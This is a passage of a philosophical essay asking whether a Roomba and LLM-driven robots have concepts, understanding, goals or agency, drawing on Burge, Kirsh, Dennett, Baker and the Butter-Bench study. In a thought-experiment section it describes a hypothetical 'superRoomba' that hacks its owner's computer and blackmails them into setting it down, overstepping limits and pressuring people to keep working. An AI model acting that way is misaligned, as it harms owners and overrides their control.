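Burge also argues against treating function as a source of content, which would rule out the bumper's function as a source. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that biological functions explain practical capacities, whereas the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". On his view, a bumper that makes the robot turn in the middle of an open floor has failed at a practical task, but this isn't enough to make its signal inaccurate. He thinks psychologists can justifiably talk about accuracy because their best explanations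 of how people see, and why they fall for illusions, depend on it, but an engineer can explain every turn the Roomba makes without mentioning accuracy.

A review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* objects that his arguments depend too heavily on vision and leave out what is distinctive about the other senses. Touch has constancies too, so the objection doesn't seem to matter for a robot that relies on touch. Someone who runs a hand up a chair leg in a dark room feels one chair leg the whole time, although different parts of the hand touch it. The Roomba's bumper provides no such constancy.

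The table compares the four marks with what the robot does.

| Mark | What it would take at a wall | What the basic Roomba does |
|---|---|---|
| A role in inference (Sellars, Brandom) | Concluding that there is no open floor ahead, and holding back if the bumper seems unreliable | Goes straight from the bumper bit to a turn |
| Free recombination (Evans) | Using one idea of a wall in many different thoughts | Stores separate bits with no parts in common |
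| Use in absence (Camp) | Thinking about a wall in another room | Keeps an average distance between bumps, which only affects how it moves |
| Constancy (Burge) | Representing one wall as the same while the readings change | Responds to readings, or to an average of them |

### How much can a robot do without concepts?

A robot that fails all four tests can still clean a floor. Years before the Roomba, Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that competent robots need no internal representations. He proposed that engineers build robots out of simple behaviours and let what the robot senses determine what it does next.

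The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) takes Brooks's challenge to be whether people do 97% of what they do without concepts. He asks about concepts rather than representations because the word "representation" is so unclear. Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with things in the world, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks used representations too.

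Kirsh concedes a lot to Brooks. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can usually see or feel whether a piece fits, and placing one piece correctly never makes another harder to place, so they have to look carefully but don't have to plan. Similarly, a robot might recognize doors by a top right corner and a bottom left corner, as long as it stays upright and the doors have the usual shape. According to Kirsh, cues like these are enough for a task if the robot can detect them from where it is and acting on them doesn't cause harm it can't undo.

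Kirsh lists vacuuming among the skills that Brooks's approach might explain, and it suits these conditions well. Cleaning one patch of floor doesn't spoil another, and the robot can come back to a patch it has missed. Falling down the stairs would be hard to undo, but the cliff sensors detect the edge in time. The task does have a few traps, such as the gap where Kulchenko's robot kept getting stuck, and the robot handles these badly.

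Kirsh then lists five kinds of activity for which cues are not enough:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for things that are beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- seeing a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel
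- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, including much of language

A good test of whether a robot vacuum has concepts is whether it can use advice. An owner might warn a human cleaner that the gap by the carpet is a trap. The cleaner would recognize the gap from either side and remember the warning a week later. To use the warning, the Roomba would need to represent the gap while it was somewhere else and recognize it from a new direction. Kirsh's definition of a concept combines these abilities. A creature with a concept can find what several things have in common, consider whether other things share it, and combine the concept with others.

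Concepts also let a creature respond to things it can't perceive. Kirsh's example is a child who doesn't hit a dog because the child knows that would hurt the dog, although the dog doesn't look as if it can feel pain. A Roomba may also turn away from a sleeping dog, but only after bumping into it, just as it would with a suitcase.

Kirsh also predicted that any plausible household robot would have to use symbolic representations at least some of the time. He was thinking of a robot that could go to the fridge and make a midnight snack, weighing taste, diet and appearance. The Roomba seems to contradict his prediction, because it became a very successful household robot without a concept of anything in the house. It shows that Brooks was right about one household task, though he claimed more than that. We would also expect the Roomba to succeed without concepts if Kirsh was right about which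 tasks need them.

### Can a category be a way of behaving?

The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues in Zurich question the assumption that a robot's categories have to be stored inside it. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) discusses an experiment in which mobile robots learned to distinguish large wooden cylinders from small ones. The robots did this reliably only when they coordinated their movements with what they sensed. Randall Beer used artificial evolution to produce a simulated agent that caught circles and avoided diamonds. When he analysed how it worked, he found no part of its network that clearly stood for circles or diamonds.

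Hoffmann and Pfeifer conclude that these categories "are in fact behaviors". A cylinder counts as small if the robot can grasp it and large if it can't. They think such categories are meaningful to the robot itself, unlike labels that people define for it. Moving also makes the sorting easier, because it produces sensor readings that the robot wouldn't get by standing still.

The Roomba sorts in a similar way when its program makes it leave a chair leg after one full circle but keep following a long wall. No single sensor reading distinguishes the two. The difference appears only because the robot drives around them. On Pfeifer's view, this would give it two categories, roughly "things I can circle" and "things I can't".

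If a category is just a behaviour, the robot can never put anything in the wrong one. This is a form of the disjunction problem, and solving it requires a standard independent of the behaviour. For Beer's agent, that standard comes from the evolutionary process, which favoured agents that caught circles, so catching a diamond would count as a failure. The Roomba's standard comes from its designers.

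So behavioural categories may show that a robot can sort things without internal labels, but they aren't yet semantic categories. Hoffmann and Pfeifer also admit that the tasks were fairly simple, and that their critics are right to ask whether the approach would work for harder ones. They suggest that stable patterns of movement, such as a running robot's gaits, could serve as simple symbols for more advanced thinking. If so, the robot would again have something it could combine and reuse, which is what Evans and Kirsh asked for.

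### Babies, dogs and bees

A test that shows the Roomba understands nothing might show the same about a baby. The philosophers respond to this in different ways.

Sellars treats grasping a concept as mastering the use of a word, so a baby who can't yet talk has no concepts, and neither does a dog. Brandom accepts that animals can be sentient, or aware in a way that thermostats are not, but says that for Sellars's purposes this makes no essential difference to what they know. On this test, the Roomba is in the same position as the parrot. Anyone who uses the test to deny that the Roomba has concepts must therefore say the same about the dog, or find another reason for treating them differently.

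Evans also thought that having concepts goes with being able to make judgements and give reasons, but that people share with animals a more basic system for getting information through the senses. Camp doesn't require language for having concepts, so in her view an animal can have them if its thinking is flexible enough. Others, such as the philosopher Susan Hurley, think that animals can have reasons for acting without full conceptual abilities.

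Kirsh is the most specific about which creatures have concepts. He thinks chimpanzees certainly have the abilities that go with concepts, dogs may have elements of them, newborn babies largely lack them but soon acquire them, and praying mantises certainly don't have them. Most animals on Earth are probably more like the mantis than the chimpanzee, so the Roomba's lack of concepts is unremarkable.

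Burge's test separates babies and many animals from the Roomba. The *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* reports his view that perception is common to human adults, infants and many animals. He includes bees, and allows that simpler organisms ate, mated and found their way around before anything represented its surroundings. This is probably the most useful of the tests for the case against the Roomba, because someone can apply it to the robot without denying that a baby sees its mother.

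Burge's test may be too easy to pass. Aguilera Dreyse (2013) argues in *Mindedness* that Burge's criterion, like those of Dretske, Fodor and others, would also apply to artifacts that nobody has good reason to credit with minds. The imaginary program that worked out a wall's distance and reflectivity from two readings might be an example, since it would give the robot a simple kind of constancy, yet an engineer could write it in a few lines.

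Burge could reply that correcting a reading isn't the same as representing a wall. But he can't dismiss the program just for being simple, because he cites evidence that some of the bumblebee's colour constancies arise in the retina, with almost no processing. Aguilera Dreyse thinks that having a mind depends on how accessible, general and integrated the whole agent's information is, rather than on any one mechanism. The basic Roomba's information is slightly accessible, since several behaviours can use the same bumper signal, but each uses it for one fixed purpose.

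### No concepts, or no understanding?

The basic Roomba has no concepts by any of these standards, but that doesn't prove it understands nothing. Kirsh points out that children don't need well-formed beliefs about liquids to drink or swim. He also mentions research showing that babies and chicks can avoid a steep drop by detecting changes in texture and motion. If a baby stops at the edge of a bed, a parent might reasonably say the baby understands it can't go further, without meaning that the baby can think about edges in general.

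Premise (3) doesn't mention concepts, and it is more plausible if semantic categories don't require them. A creature that perceives a drop represents it accurately or inaccurately, and Burge thinks it can do this without concepts. Kirsh likewise thinks a visual system can represent edges and textures without having concepts of them. If the premise did require concepts, anyone who accepted it would have to say that newborn babies understand nothing or almost nothing.

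On the weaker reading, the Roomba still fails, because it registers a weak reflection at the top of the stairs and doesn't perceive the drop. A critic can therefore accept that the baby understands something about the edge and deny that the robot does. This position holds if understanding means grasping what something is or means. But someone who thinks understanding is a matter of competence can point out that the baby and the robot both stopped in time.

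## Would maps, object recognition or a language model make a difference?

The basic Roomba is close to the simplest robot that can clean a floor, so it may fail the philosophers' tests only because it is so simple. We can find out which premises depend on its simplicity by improving the robot a little at a time.

### From spinning wheels to a superRoomba

Contributors to an online discussion of minds and values imagined a series of increasingly capable Roombas. Somebody has lifted the first one off the floor, and its wheels spin in the air. One contributor joked that it thinks it is cleaning a room that doesn't exist. The next robot measures the force on its wheels and stops when the force disappears. The last, the superRoomba, considers the possibility that someone has picked it up, even though its wheels are turning as if it were cleaning. It checks this with an inertial sensor, which detects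 changes in motion. Then it tries to get back to work, in the most extravagant version by breaking into its owner's computer and blackmailing them into putting it down.

Real Roombas are already at the second stage, because the wheel-drop switch shuts the robot down if the wheel stays down. The switch adds one more reading and one more rule, but few people would say that it gives the robot an idea of being in the air.

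People waste effort too. Another contributor imagined a proofreader whose employer gave a false name and will never read the corrections or pay for them. The proofreader's work is as useless as the Roomba's, but a proofreader who was warned would investigate and probably stop.

One contributor proposed that the superRoomba differs from the others because it has a model of the world that includes itself. Since "model" is a vague word, the contributor also suggested a test that doesn't require looking inside the robot. The test involves changing the robot or its surroundings in ways its designers never planned for, such as replacing the suction with a can of black spray paint, or putting the robot on a floor that gives off dirt when disturbed. The basic Roomba would leave the first floor black and the second dirtier than before. The superRoomba would eventually work out what had changed and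 find a way to get the floor clean.

This test gives no sharp boundary, because a robot might cope with two tricks out of ten, or with seven. Having beliefs and values need not come in degrees too. Someone else in the discussion argued that it must, because we can imagine an endless series of slightly better Roombas, but a gradual series can still include a sharp change. Water heated one degree at a time still starts to boil at a particular temperature.

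A sharp change, like water boiling, might come with the first robot that predicts a reading and, if the prediction fails, treats one of its stored values as wrong. The force-sensing robot doesn't do this, because its rule goes straight from "no force" to "stop". But comparing one prediction with one reading could take a single line of code, and it would be odd if that line made the difference between understanding something and understanding nothing. The superRoomba is impressive because it can check its assumptions about almost anything, which is again a matter of degree. Someone who agrees with Searle would say that no robot in the series, including the one that resorts to blackmail, understands anything.

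### Dennett's improved thermostat

Dennett describes a similar series in "True Believers" (1981), starting with a thermostat. A simple thermostat has so little connection with rooms that, with a different input and output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. Little in its internal states makes them about temperature in particular.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear to hear them say they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the draught-proofing. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything but keeping a room warm. In logical terms, fewer models satisfy the system formed by its internal states. Dennett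 thinks that only one interpretation eventually remains practical, although others are always possible in principle. He finds no single point at which the device begins to represent the world.

The same applies to the Roomba. The basic Roomba's internal states would still make sense if its bumper signal came from a doorbell instead. But if a robot combined a map, camera images and spoken requests about the kitchen, it would be very hard to find another set of inputs that made sense of all its internal states. This counts against premise (2), that sorting by form and sensor reading never amounts to a semantic category, because enough sorting, connected in enough ways, might settle what the states are about.

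A critic could reply that fitting something isn't the same as being about it. A key with more notches fits fewer locks, but it still isn't about the lock it opens. Unlike a key, some robots can detect that their information doesn't match their surroundings and change it. So we need to look at what each upgrade lets a robot infer and whether the robot can correct its own mistakes.

### A map with named rooms

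A mapping Roomba can use information about a wall it isn't touching. When its owner sends it from the bedroom to the kitchen, the wall between the two rooms affects its route long before the robot could bump into it. Camp requires that concepts be usable when the things they represent are absent. The robot's use of its map partly meets this requirement, although it uses the map only to get around.

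The robot can also be wrong about where it is. Suppose its wheel count puts it 5 metres along a hallway, but it has slipped on the carpet and is only at 4.5 metres. If the camera detects a ceiling light that the program has stored at 4.5 metres, the program can correct its estimate. No observer has to identify the error, because the program has two sources of information about the same position and changes the estimate when they disagree. The basic Roomba can't correct an error this way when grit jams its bumper. It is therefore much more plausible that a mapping robot represents its position, rightly or wrongly, than that the basic Roomba represents an obstacle.

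The robot uses room names only as labels for areas on its map, so its program would work just as well with any other names. If the owner accidentally labels the bathroom "kitchen" and sends the robot to clean the kitchen, it will clean the bathroom without detecting the mistake, because its program doesn't link the word "kitchen" to a room with a cooker.

A map could let the robot take simple advice. If the software lets the owner close off part of the map, they can mark the gap where the robot gets stuck, and it will avoid that gap on later runs, whichever side it comes from. A human cleaner given the same advice would also avoid an identical gap in the next room, but the robot won't, because the owner has marked a place rather than a kind of gap.

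### A camera that recognises a sock

According to BGR's *5 Unexpected Features You Might Find On Your Robot Vacuum*, a robot vacuum that Roborock released in 2025 uses cameras to identify small items such as socks, toys and cables. It lifts each item with a mechanical arm and carries it to a place the owner has chosen, such as one spot for flip-flops and the bin for paper towels. BGR writes that the robot "intelligently understands what is in front of it".

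The label "sock" affects more of this robot's behavior than the bumper bit does in a basic Roomba, because it affects both which objects the robot picks up and where it takes them. But the robot can pick up socks and put them away without concluding that a sock belongs to someone, or that there may be another one nearby.

A camera also allows new mistakes. If the robot labels a shoelace as a cable, it is wrong by the standard of the people who labelled its training pictures. Whether the robot can detect the mistake depends on what its program does next.

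The *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) describes a robot that identifies stains and goes over them repeatedly. It can respond to a dried coffee stain, which never sets off a basic Roomba's dirt sensor. Suppose a robot like this mistakes a dark flower on a rug for a stain. If it always makes three passes, it will scrub the flower three times and drive off. But if it looks again after each pass, it could discover its mistake when scrubbing makes no difference, and stop treating the flower as a stain. It would then be a little like John in the tie shop, who learned not to trust how colours looked under electric light.

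### Where do the labels come from?

Roboticists call labels such as "kitchen" and "sock" semantic. Freestone argues in *Semantics in robotics* that these labels depend on conventions of human behaviour, and that a robot can't extract information that its surroundings don't contain. For example, an ornamental mug may have exactly the same shape as a mug people drink from, so the robot can't learn that nobody in the house uses it, however often it scans it. Similarly, a room with a bed in it may be a bedroom, a studio flat, or a garage where someone is storing the bed before selling it. It may also be a study that sometimes has guests, and it is a study because the people who live there treat it as one.

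Freestone objects to researchers who hope that robots will recognise the type of a room on their first visit without prior knowledge, or discover every use of an object by looking at it. People can't do this either. When they seem to see at once what a room is for, they are relying on what they have learned about other rooms. An archaeologist who finds an unfamiliar tool with nothing around it has the same problem as the robot. Freestone accepts that robots could learn conventions by interacting with people, or that engineers could supply them.

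This argument gives less support to premise (2) than it might seem to. A robot may not be able to get human labels right just by sorting sensor readings, but children also learn the word "kitchen" from other people, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand it. Freestone doesn't claim that human minds contain a special kind of meaning that robots lack, and recommends treating aboutness as a product of how people think rather than a feature of the world.

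Some of the categories that matter most for vacuuming don't depend on human conventions. Laces and tassels tangle the brushes whatever people call them, and a robot could learn to recognise such things by getting tangled. Freestone notes that roboticists don't use the word "semantic" for categories that concern only the robot's own actions. But Dretske and Harnad would probably find these categories the most promising, because the robot could learn them from its own mistakes. It could discover for itself that socks jam the brushes, but it would have to learn from the household that a particular sock belongs to the dog.

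### A language model in charge

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, so they pick up many of the conventions a camera can't supply. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that Google researchers used this in a 2022 system called SayCan. A language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant first getting a rag and going to the spill, and its general knowledge would help it avoid using a placemat instead.

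In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the company Andon Labs put six language models in charge of a close relative of the Roomba. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray for carrying things, on a wheeled base made by iRobot. At each step, the model received information such as photos and a map, then chose an action, such as driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on the map or sending a message. It didn't control the motors directly. Sharrock and colleagues chose a simple robot so they could test the models' planning without also testing the fine control of arms and hands.

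The full task was to respond to the request "pass the butter". Sharrock and colleagues tested five parts of it separately, then the full task. They ran each model five times on each task. For comparison, three people steered the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout in advance.

| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
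| Go to the exit and find some packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Say which package probably contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that a person has left their usual place, and ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms they have taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger | 27% | 40% | 100% |

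Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 40%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 30%. The people averaged 95%. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specially for robots scored only 27%.

The package task shows most clearly what a language model can add. GPT-5 moved the robot closer to three packages, read a paper bag's sticker about chilling perishables, and concluded that the butter was in the bag. The bag didn't look like butter, so GPT-5 had to connect butter with perishable food and keeping things cold. Brandom expects this kind of inference from someone who has a concept, and the basic Roomba can't make it.

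The models were much worse at correcting mistakes. In the absence task, the map showed a person at a desk, but the person had moved. The robot only had to notice this and either ask where the person was or keep looking. None of the models did so in 30 total attempts. A mapping Roomba, by contrast, routinely corrects its estimate of its own position, although it can be wrong about little else.

Some models also drove the robot down stairs until Sharrock and colleagues explained that it had wheels. Even then, a model that was trying to warn people about some stairs moved closer to take a photo and drove off the edge. Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* reports that the robot could solve maths problems that nobody at the company could, but kept driving off the stairs when staff asked it to clean the office. The basic Roomba turns away from stairs, even though it has no category for them.

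Newer models have done better with other robots. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, directs a humanoid robot. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and the system built a digital copy of the room to keep track of things out of sight. A person then said they had forgotten their medicine, and asked the robot to fetch it and throw away a spoiled carton. Without being told where the medicine was, the robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer and opened it. When the robot fails to grasp something, it tries a different grip or position, and if that doesn't work, Astra makes a new plan.

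The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stands still while waiting for Astra's output. But the robot can use information about things it can't see, draw conclusions from a request and change its plan when something goes wrong. A robot vacuum with these abilities would pass several of the tests that the basic Roomba fails.

### What do the scores measure?

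Butter-Bench gives only a rough measure of competence. A model that succeeds in two attempts out of five gets 40%, but its long-run success rate could plausibly be anything from about 5% to 85%. A model may also succeed by luck. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen three times out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues don't think it understood the map. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line, ignoring the walls, and after repeated failures the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident.

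Failures are just as hard to interpret. The people failed the waiting task about a third of the time, although they obviously knew what waiting for someone means. (Sharrock and colleagues also give a failure rate of 50%, and suspect that their messaging system was hard to use.) Claude Opus 4.1 failed the package task after identifying the right bag as a likely candidate. It turned the robot to get a better view, lost sight of the packages and ended the attempt. A person could do the same and still understand what butter is.

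What a model writes isn't a reliable guide either. In an early trial, when the robot's battery was running low and the charger had stopped working, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of text, including "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", a diagnosis of "docking anxiety" and a song about failing to dock. This reads like a parody of science fiction, which a language model can produce without being conscious or anxious. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't get newer models to respond this way.

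Later tests show how much a score can depend on the robot's body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test from November 2026 with 16 complete jobs in places such as cafés and warehouses. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them when it controlled freely moving grippers. Neither it nor any of the other eight models finished a single job when controlling a robot with a body and two arms. Presumably Claude Fable 5.2 understood the jobs equally well both times.

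A robot's performance also depends on its control software. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, succeeding in five of ten attempts with the original software and all ten with improved software. Astra itself did not change, so the success rate is not a measure of its understanding.

The choice of tasks can also decide which model comes first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra briefly had the top score. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but badly on tasks that needed precise movements. With a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

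A better test of understanding would check whether the robot can use what it has learned about a particular household. *LUDIUS* (2026) comes closer, with 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks of home life. In one example, someone is tying their shoes by the door, and the robot has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The test covers how people react to the robot and what it remembers from earlier episodes. This would help show whether a robot can learn the local conventions that Freestone thinks it can't get from objects alone. But even a perfect score wouldn't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness.

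### Which premises change?

The upgrades most affect premise (1), that the robot acts only on syntactic and feature-based categories. "Feature-based" is a poor description of how GPT-5 connected a paper bag with butter, because no single sensor reading links the two. But a language model is still a program that handles numbers by their form, so Searle could object to it as he did to Schank's program.

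Premise (2) now depends more on which theory of meaning is right. Someone who thinks meaning comes from use and correction has good reason to say that the mapping robot represents its position and a robot like HomeBody's represents many more things. They could still deny that the basic Roomba represents anything.

People disagree about whether language models understand anything at all. Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) applies his account of symbol grounding to them. On this account, a learner might have to connect only about 1,000 words directly to things by trial and error before definitions could supply the rest. Harnad thinks language models haven't learned even these words this way, and that they cheat by using a vast store of text from people who have. Nonzero disagrees, at least about models connected to cameras. It argues that such a model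 can recognise an apple, say that it is a fruit and suggest making a pie, and that if this counts as understanding in a person, it should count in the model too. A vacuum robot should be able to meet Harnad's condition more easily than a chatbot, because it can bump into things and find out what happens. But the models in Butter-Bench learned their words before they controlled a robot, and Sharrock and colleagues cleared the models' context between tasks, so a model that drove the robot off the stairs in one task couldn't remember it in the next.

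## Can the robot have goals and be an agent without understanding?

Better sensors and software might help a robot understand more, but premise (5) is the separate claim that intentional agency requires understanding. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that the basic Roomba understands nothing and still say that it acts because it wants to clean the floor.

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong traces objections of this kind to the idea that agents act for reasons. If having reasons requires some understanding, a system that understands nothing can't be an agent. The strength of this argument depends on what acting for a reason involves.

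### Beliefs and desires as causes

The usual account of agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On this account, a person acts intentionally when mental states such as beliefs and desires cause the action in the right way and also rationalise it, meaning they make it reasonable from the person's point of view. For example, someone might carry a chair out of the kitchen because they want a clear floor and believe that moving the chair will clear it. Their goal comes from the desire, and the belief gives them a way to reach it.

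The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. Berkich describes a man, Smith, who boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's belief and desire caused him to board, but he ends up where he wanted to be only by luck.

People also do things unintentionally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If a Roomba hits a vase and knocks it over, but does nothing intentionally, not even turning or driving forward, then on this view the collision made the vase fall, but the Roomba didn't perform an accidental action as a person might.

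The standard theory supports (5) because beliefs and desires have content. The person with the chair has to represent the chair as in the way and connect this with what they want. Even if the Roomba's bumper signal means "solid obstacle", its program just applies a rule to the signal and doesn't connect it with a desire.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher can accept the theory as an account of intentional agency and still believe there are simpler kinds of agency. The Roomba might be an agent of one of these simpler kinds, provided it has goals.

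### Whose goal is a clean floor?

In the online discussion that produced the superRoomba, one contributor thought that cleaning floors was the robot's own goal, because its designers built it to do that and it does. A Roomba owner replied that this shows only what the designers wanted. The owner accepted that their robot had the purpose of removing heavy dirt, because it would work on an unusually dirty patch until the patch was no longer filthy. But the owner argued that it couldn't be aiming at a clean room, because it couldn't detect that a whole room was clean and stopped when its battery ran out or someone switched it off.

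The opponent called this hair-splitting, because designers try to give a machine the purpose they have in mind. They do try, but the purpose that explains why something exists can differ from what it aims at. Other contributors gave examples from evolution. Mating evolved because it produces offspring, yet a sterilised dog keeps trying to mate, and a couple who use a condom haven't failed to achieve their own goal.

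The owner suggested settling the matter with the test for a controlled variable, a quantity that a system keeps close to some value. An experimenter disturbs the quantity and sees whether the system restores it. For example, suppose opening a window on a cold day would normally cool a room from 20 to 15 degrees. If the heating comes on and the room stays at 19.5 degrees, the thermostat is probably controlling the temperature. To make sure, the experimenter can keep the thermostat's sensor warm. The heating should then stay off and the room should cool.

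The same test works for a dirty patch. If someone scatters sand under the Roomba, grains hit the dirt sensor and the robot keeps cleaning that spot. Adding more sand makes it clean for longer, and disconnecting the sensor stops the extra cleaning. The robot therefore controls how much dirt hits its sensor. A robot that made one extra pass, however much sand was left, would respond to dirt without controlling the amount.

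To test whether the robot has the goal of a clean room, the experimenter can scatter sand in a corner that it has already cleaned. The robot may come across the sand later and remove it, but it would have been just as likely to return to that corner without the sand. The sand doesn't make it search the room or keep it running until the corner is clean. So the basic Roomba fails this test, even though rooms usually end up cleaner after it has run.

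The owner thought a better sensor could change this result. If a robot kept track of how long ago it last picked up dirt and which parts of the floor it had covered, it could keep cleaning until the whole room was clean. A clean room would then be the robot's purpose as well as its designers'.

The test supports the owner, but it also has some surprising results. If someone nudges the Roomba a centimetre away from a wall it is following, it returns. Being close to a wall is therefore one of its clearest goals by this test, although the designers wanted this only so that the robot would reach more of the floor. A toilet cistern also passes, because it refills to the same level after every flush. Anyone who doesn't want to credit cisterns with goals has to require more than control.

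### A utility function for a brick

The owner's opponent also claimed that a Roomba could be modelled as a utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each action or outcome, and a maximiser chooses whichever available option has the highest number. The opponent was right that such a function exists for any machine, but the owner pointed out how easy it is to invent one:

*U*(*a*) = 1 if *a* is what the machine does, and 0 if it is anything else

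We can describe anything as maximising a utility function if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. When the Roomba hits a chair leg and spins left, spinning left has a utility of 1 and driving forward has a utility of 0. If its battery dies, staying still has a utility of 1. A brick on the kitchen floor also maximises utility, because doing nothing has a utility of 1. No behaviour could prove such a description wrong, because we work out the function from the behaviour itself.

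A more informative utility function can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the Roomba's utility is the grams of dirt it removes, and the robot is in a doorway with 50 grams of dirt in the room on its left and 5 grams in the room on its right. A maximiser that knew this would go left, but the basic Roomba is as likely to go right. A defender of this function could reasonably reply that the robot doesn't know where the dirt is, but they then have to say what it does believe. If they can change their answer every time the robot turns, their theory is as empty as the one about the brick.

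The opponent replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology and is still useful. But the theorem rules things out, such as a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 6, while the function that fits the brick rules out nothing. Another contributor added that knowing what people want is useful because it narrows down the many things they might do. A thermostat can do very little, so we can already predict its behaviour from its design. The owner kept asking for a thermostat's utility function and never got an answer that satisfied them.

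### Is the robot's agency borrowed?

The Roomba does control how much dirt hits its sensor, but only because engineers built it to. Berkich considers the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, much as a fuel gauge's meaning comes from the people who use it.

This view fits some machines well. Berkich describes a wind-up toy car that came with a set of notched plastic disks. As a disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the wheels, so each disk sent the car along a particular route. Whoever carved the disk decided everything the car would do. But other machines can get information that their programmers never had, through sensors or by learning from trial and error. Engineers can also evolve programs by repeatedly making altered copies and keeping the ones that work best.

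Of these, the basic Roomba has only sensors. Nobody set its route in advance, because the route depends on where the chairs are. Still, engineers decided when and how the robot would turn. The random numbers in its program make it harder to predict but no more independent, just as tossing a coin wouldn't make the toy car an agent. On the view Berkich discusses, a machine can surprise its designer and still have only derived agency.

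The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity are a better case for a machine with intentions of its own. Mission control told them where to go, but they built maps, compared possible routes by their slopes and obstacles, and chose between them. Berkich considers this a very crude way of forming an intention, though he admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. It doesn't seem to matter much that mission control chose the destination. An employee who works out how to get to an address their boss gave them still acts intentionally. Unlike the rovers, the basic Roomba never compares routes.

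### A critic who says computers can't act

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker would have denied that even the rovers act. In a 1981 paper that Berkich examines, she argued that agents must be able to form intentions, and that forming one means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing the thought. That takes a first-person perspective, which no description of a person can replace. For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. However much he learns about "the killer", he still has to realise "it was me".

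Baker thought that a computer could never take this step, because it only applies rules to impersonal information. She concluded that computers can't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes. If she was right, a Roomba cleans a floor only in the sense that detergent cleans a stain, a comparison Wong uses to explain the sceptics' position.

Berkich replies that Baker asks too much even of people. He imagines Thog, a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", the tiger would probably catch him. Davidson's theory requires only that Thog want to be safe and believe that climbing will make him safe. This belief is about Thog, but he doesn't need to reflect on himself to have it. A robot might represent itself in the same limited way without being self-conscious.

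Baker later accepted that infants and dogs have a rudimentary first-person perspective and a minimal kind of agency. A dog can want its bone, remember where it buried it, and go there to dig without having any concept of itself. The Roomba's program also works from the robot's position, in the sense that "right" in the code means the robot's right. But the robot has no memory of where anything is, and nothing in its program corresponds to the dog's desire for the bone. Even Baker's later, broader view therefore gives us little reason to call the Roomba an agent.

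### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that artificial systems can have goals if they learn in the right way. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. He argues that this view is too broad, because AlexNet, a neural network that labels pictures, would then be an agent. AlexNet learned to respond with "panda" to patterns that indicate pandas, but its answer doesn't affect which picture it gets next, and it isn't trying to achieve anything.

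In Butlin's view, an agent has to learn to do things for their instrumental value, which means doing them because of what they make possible later. Programs can learn this through reinforcement learning, in which they receive numerical rewards. One method, Q-learning, stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

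*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

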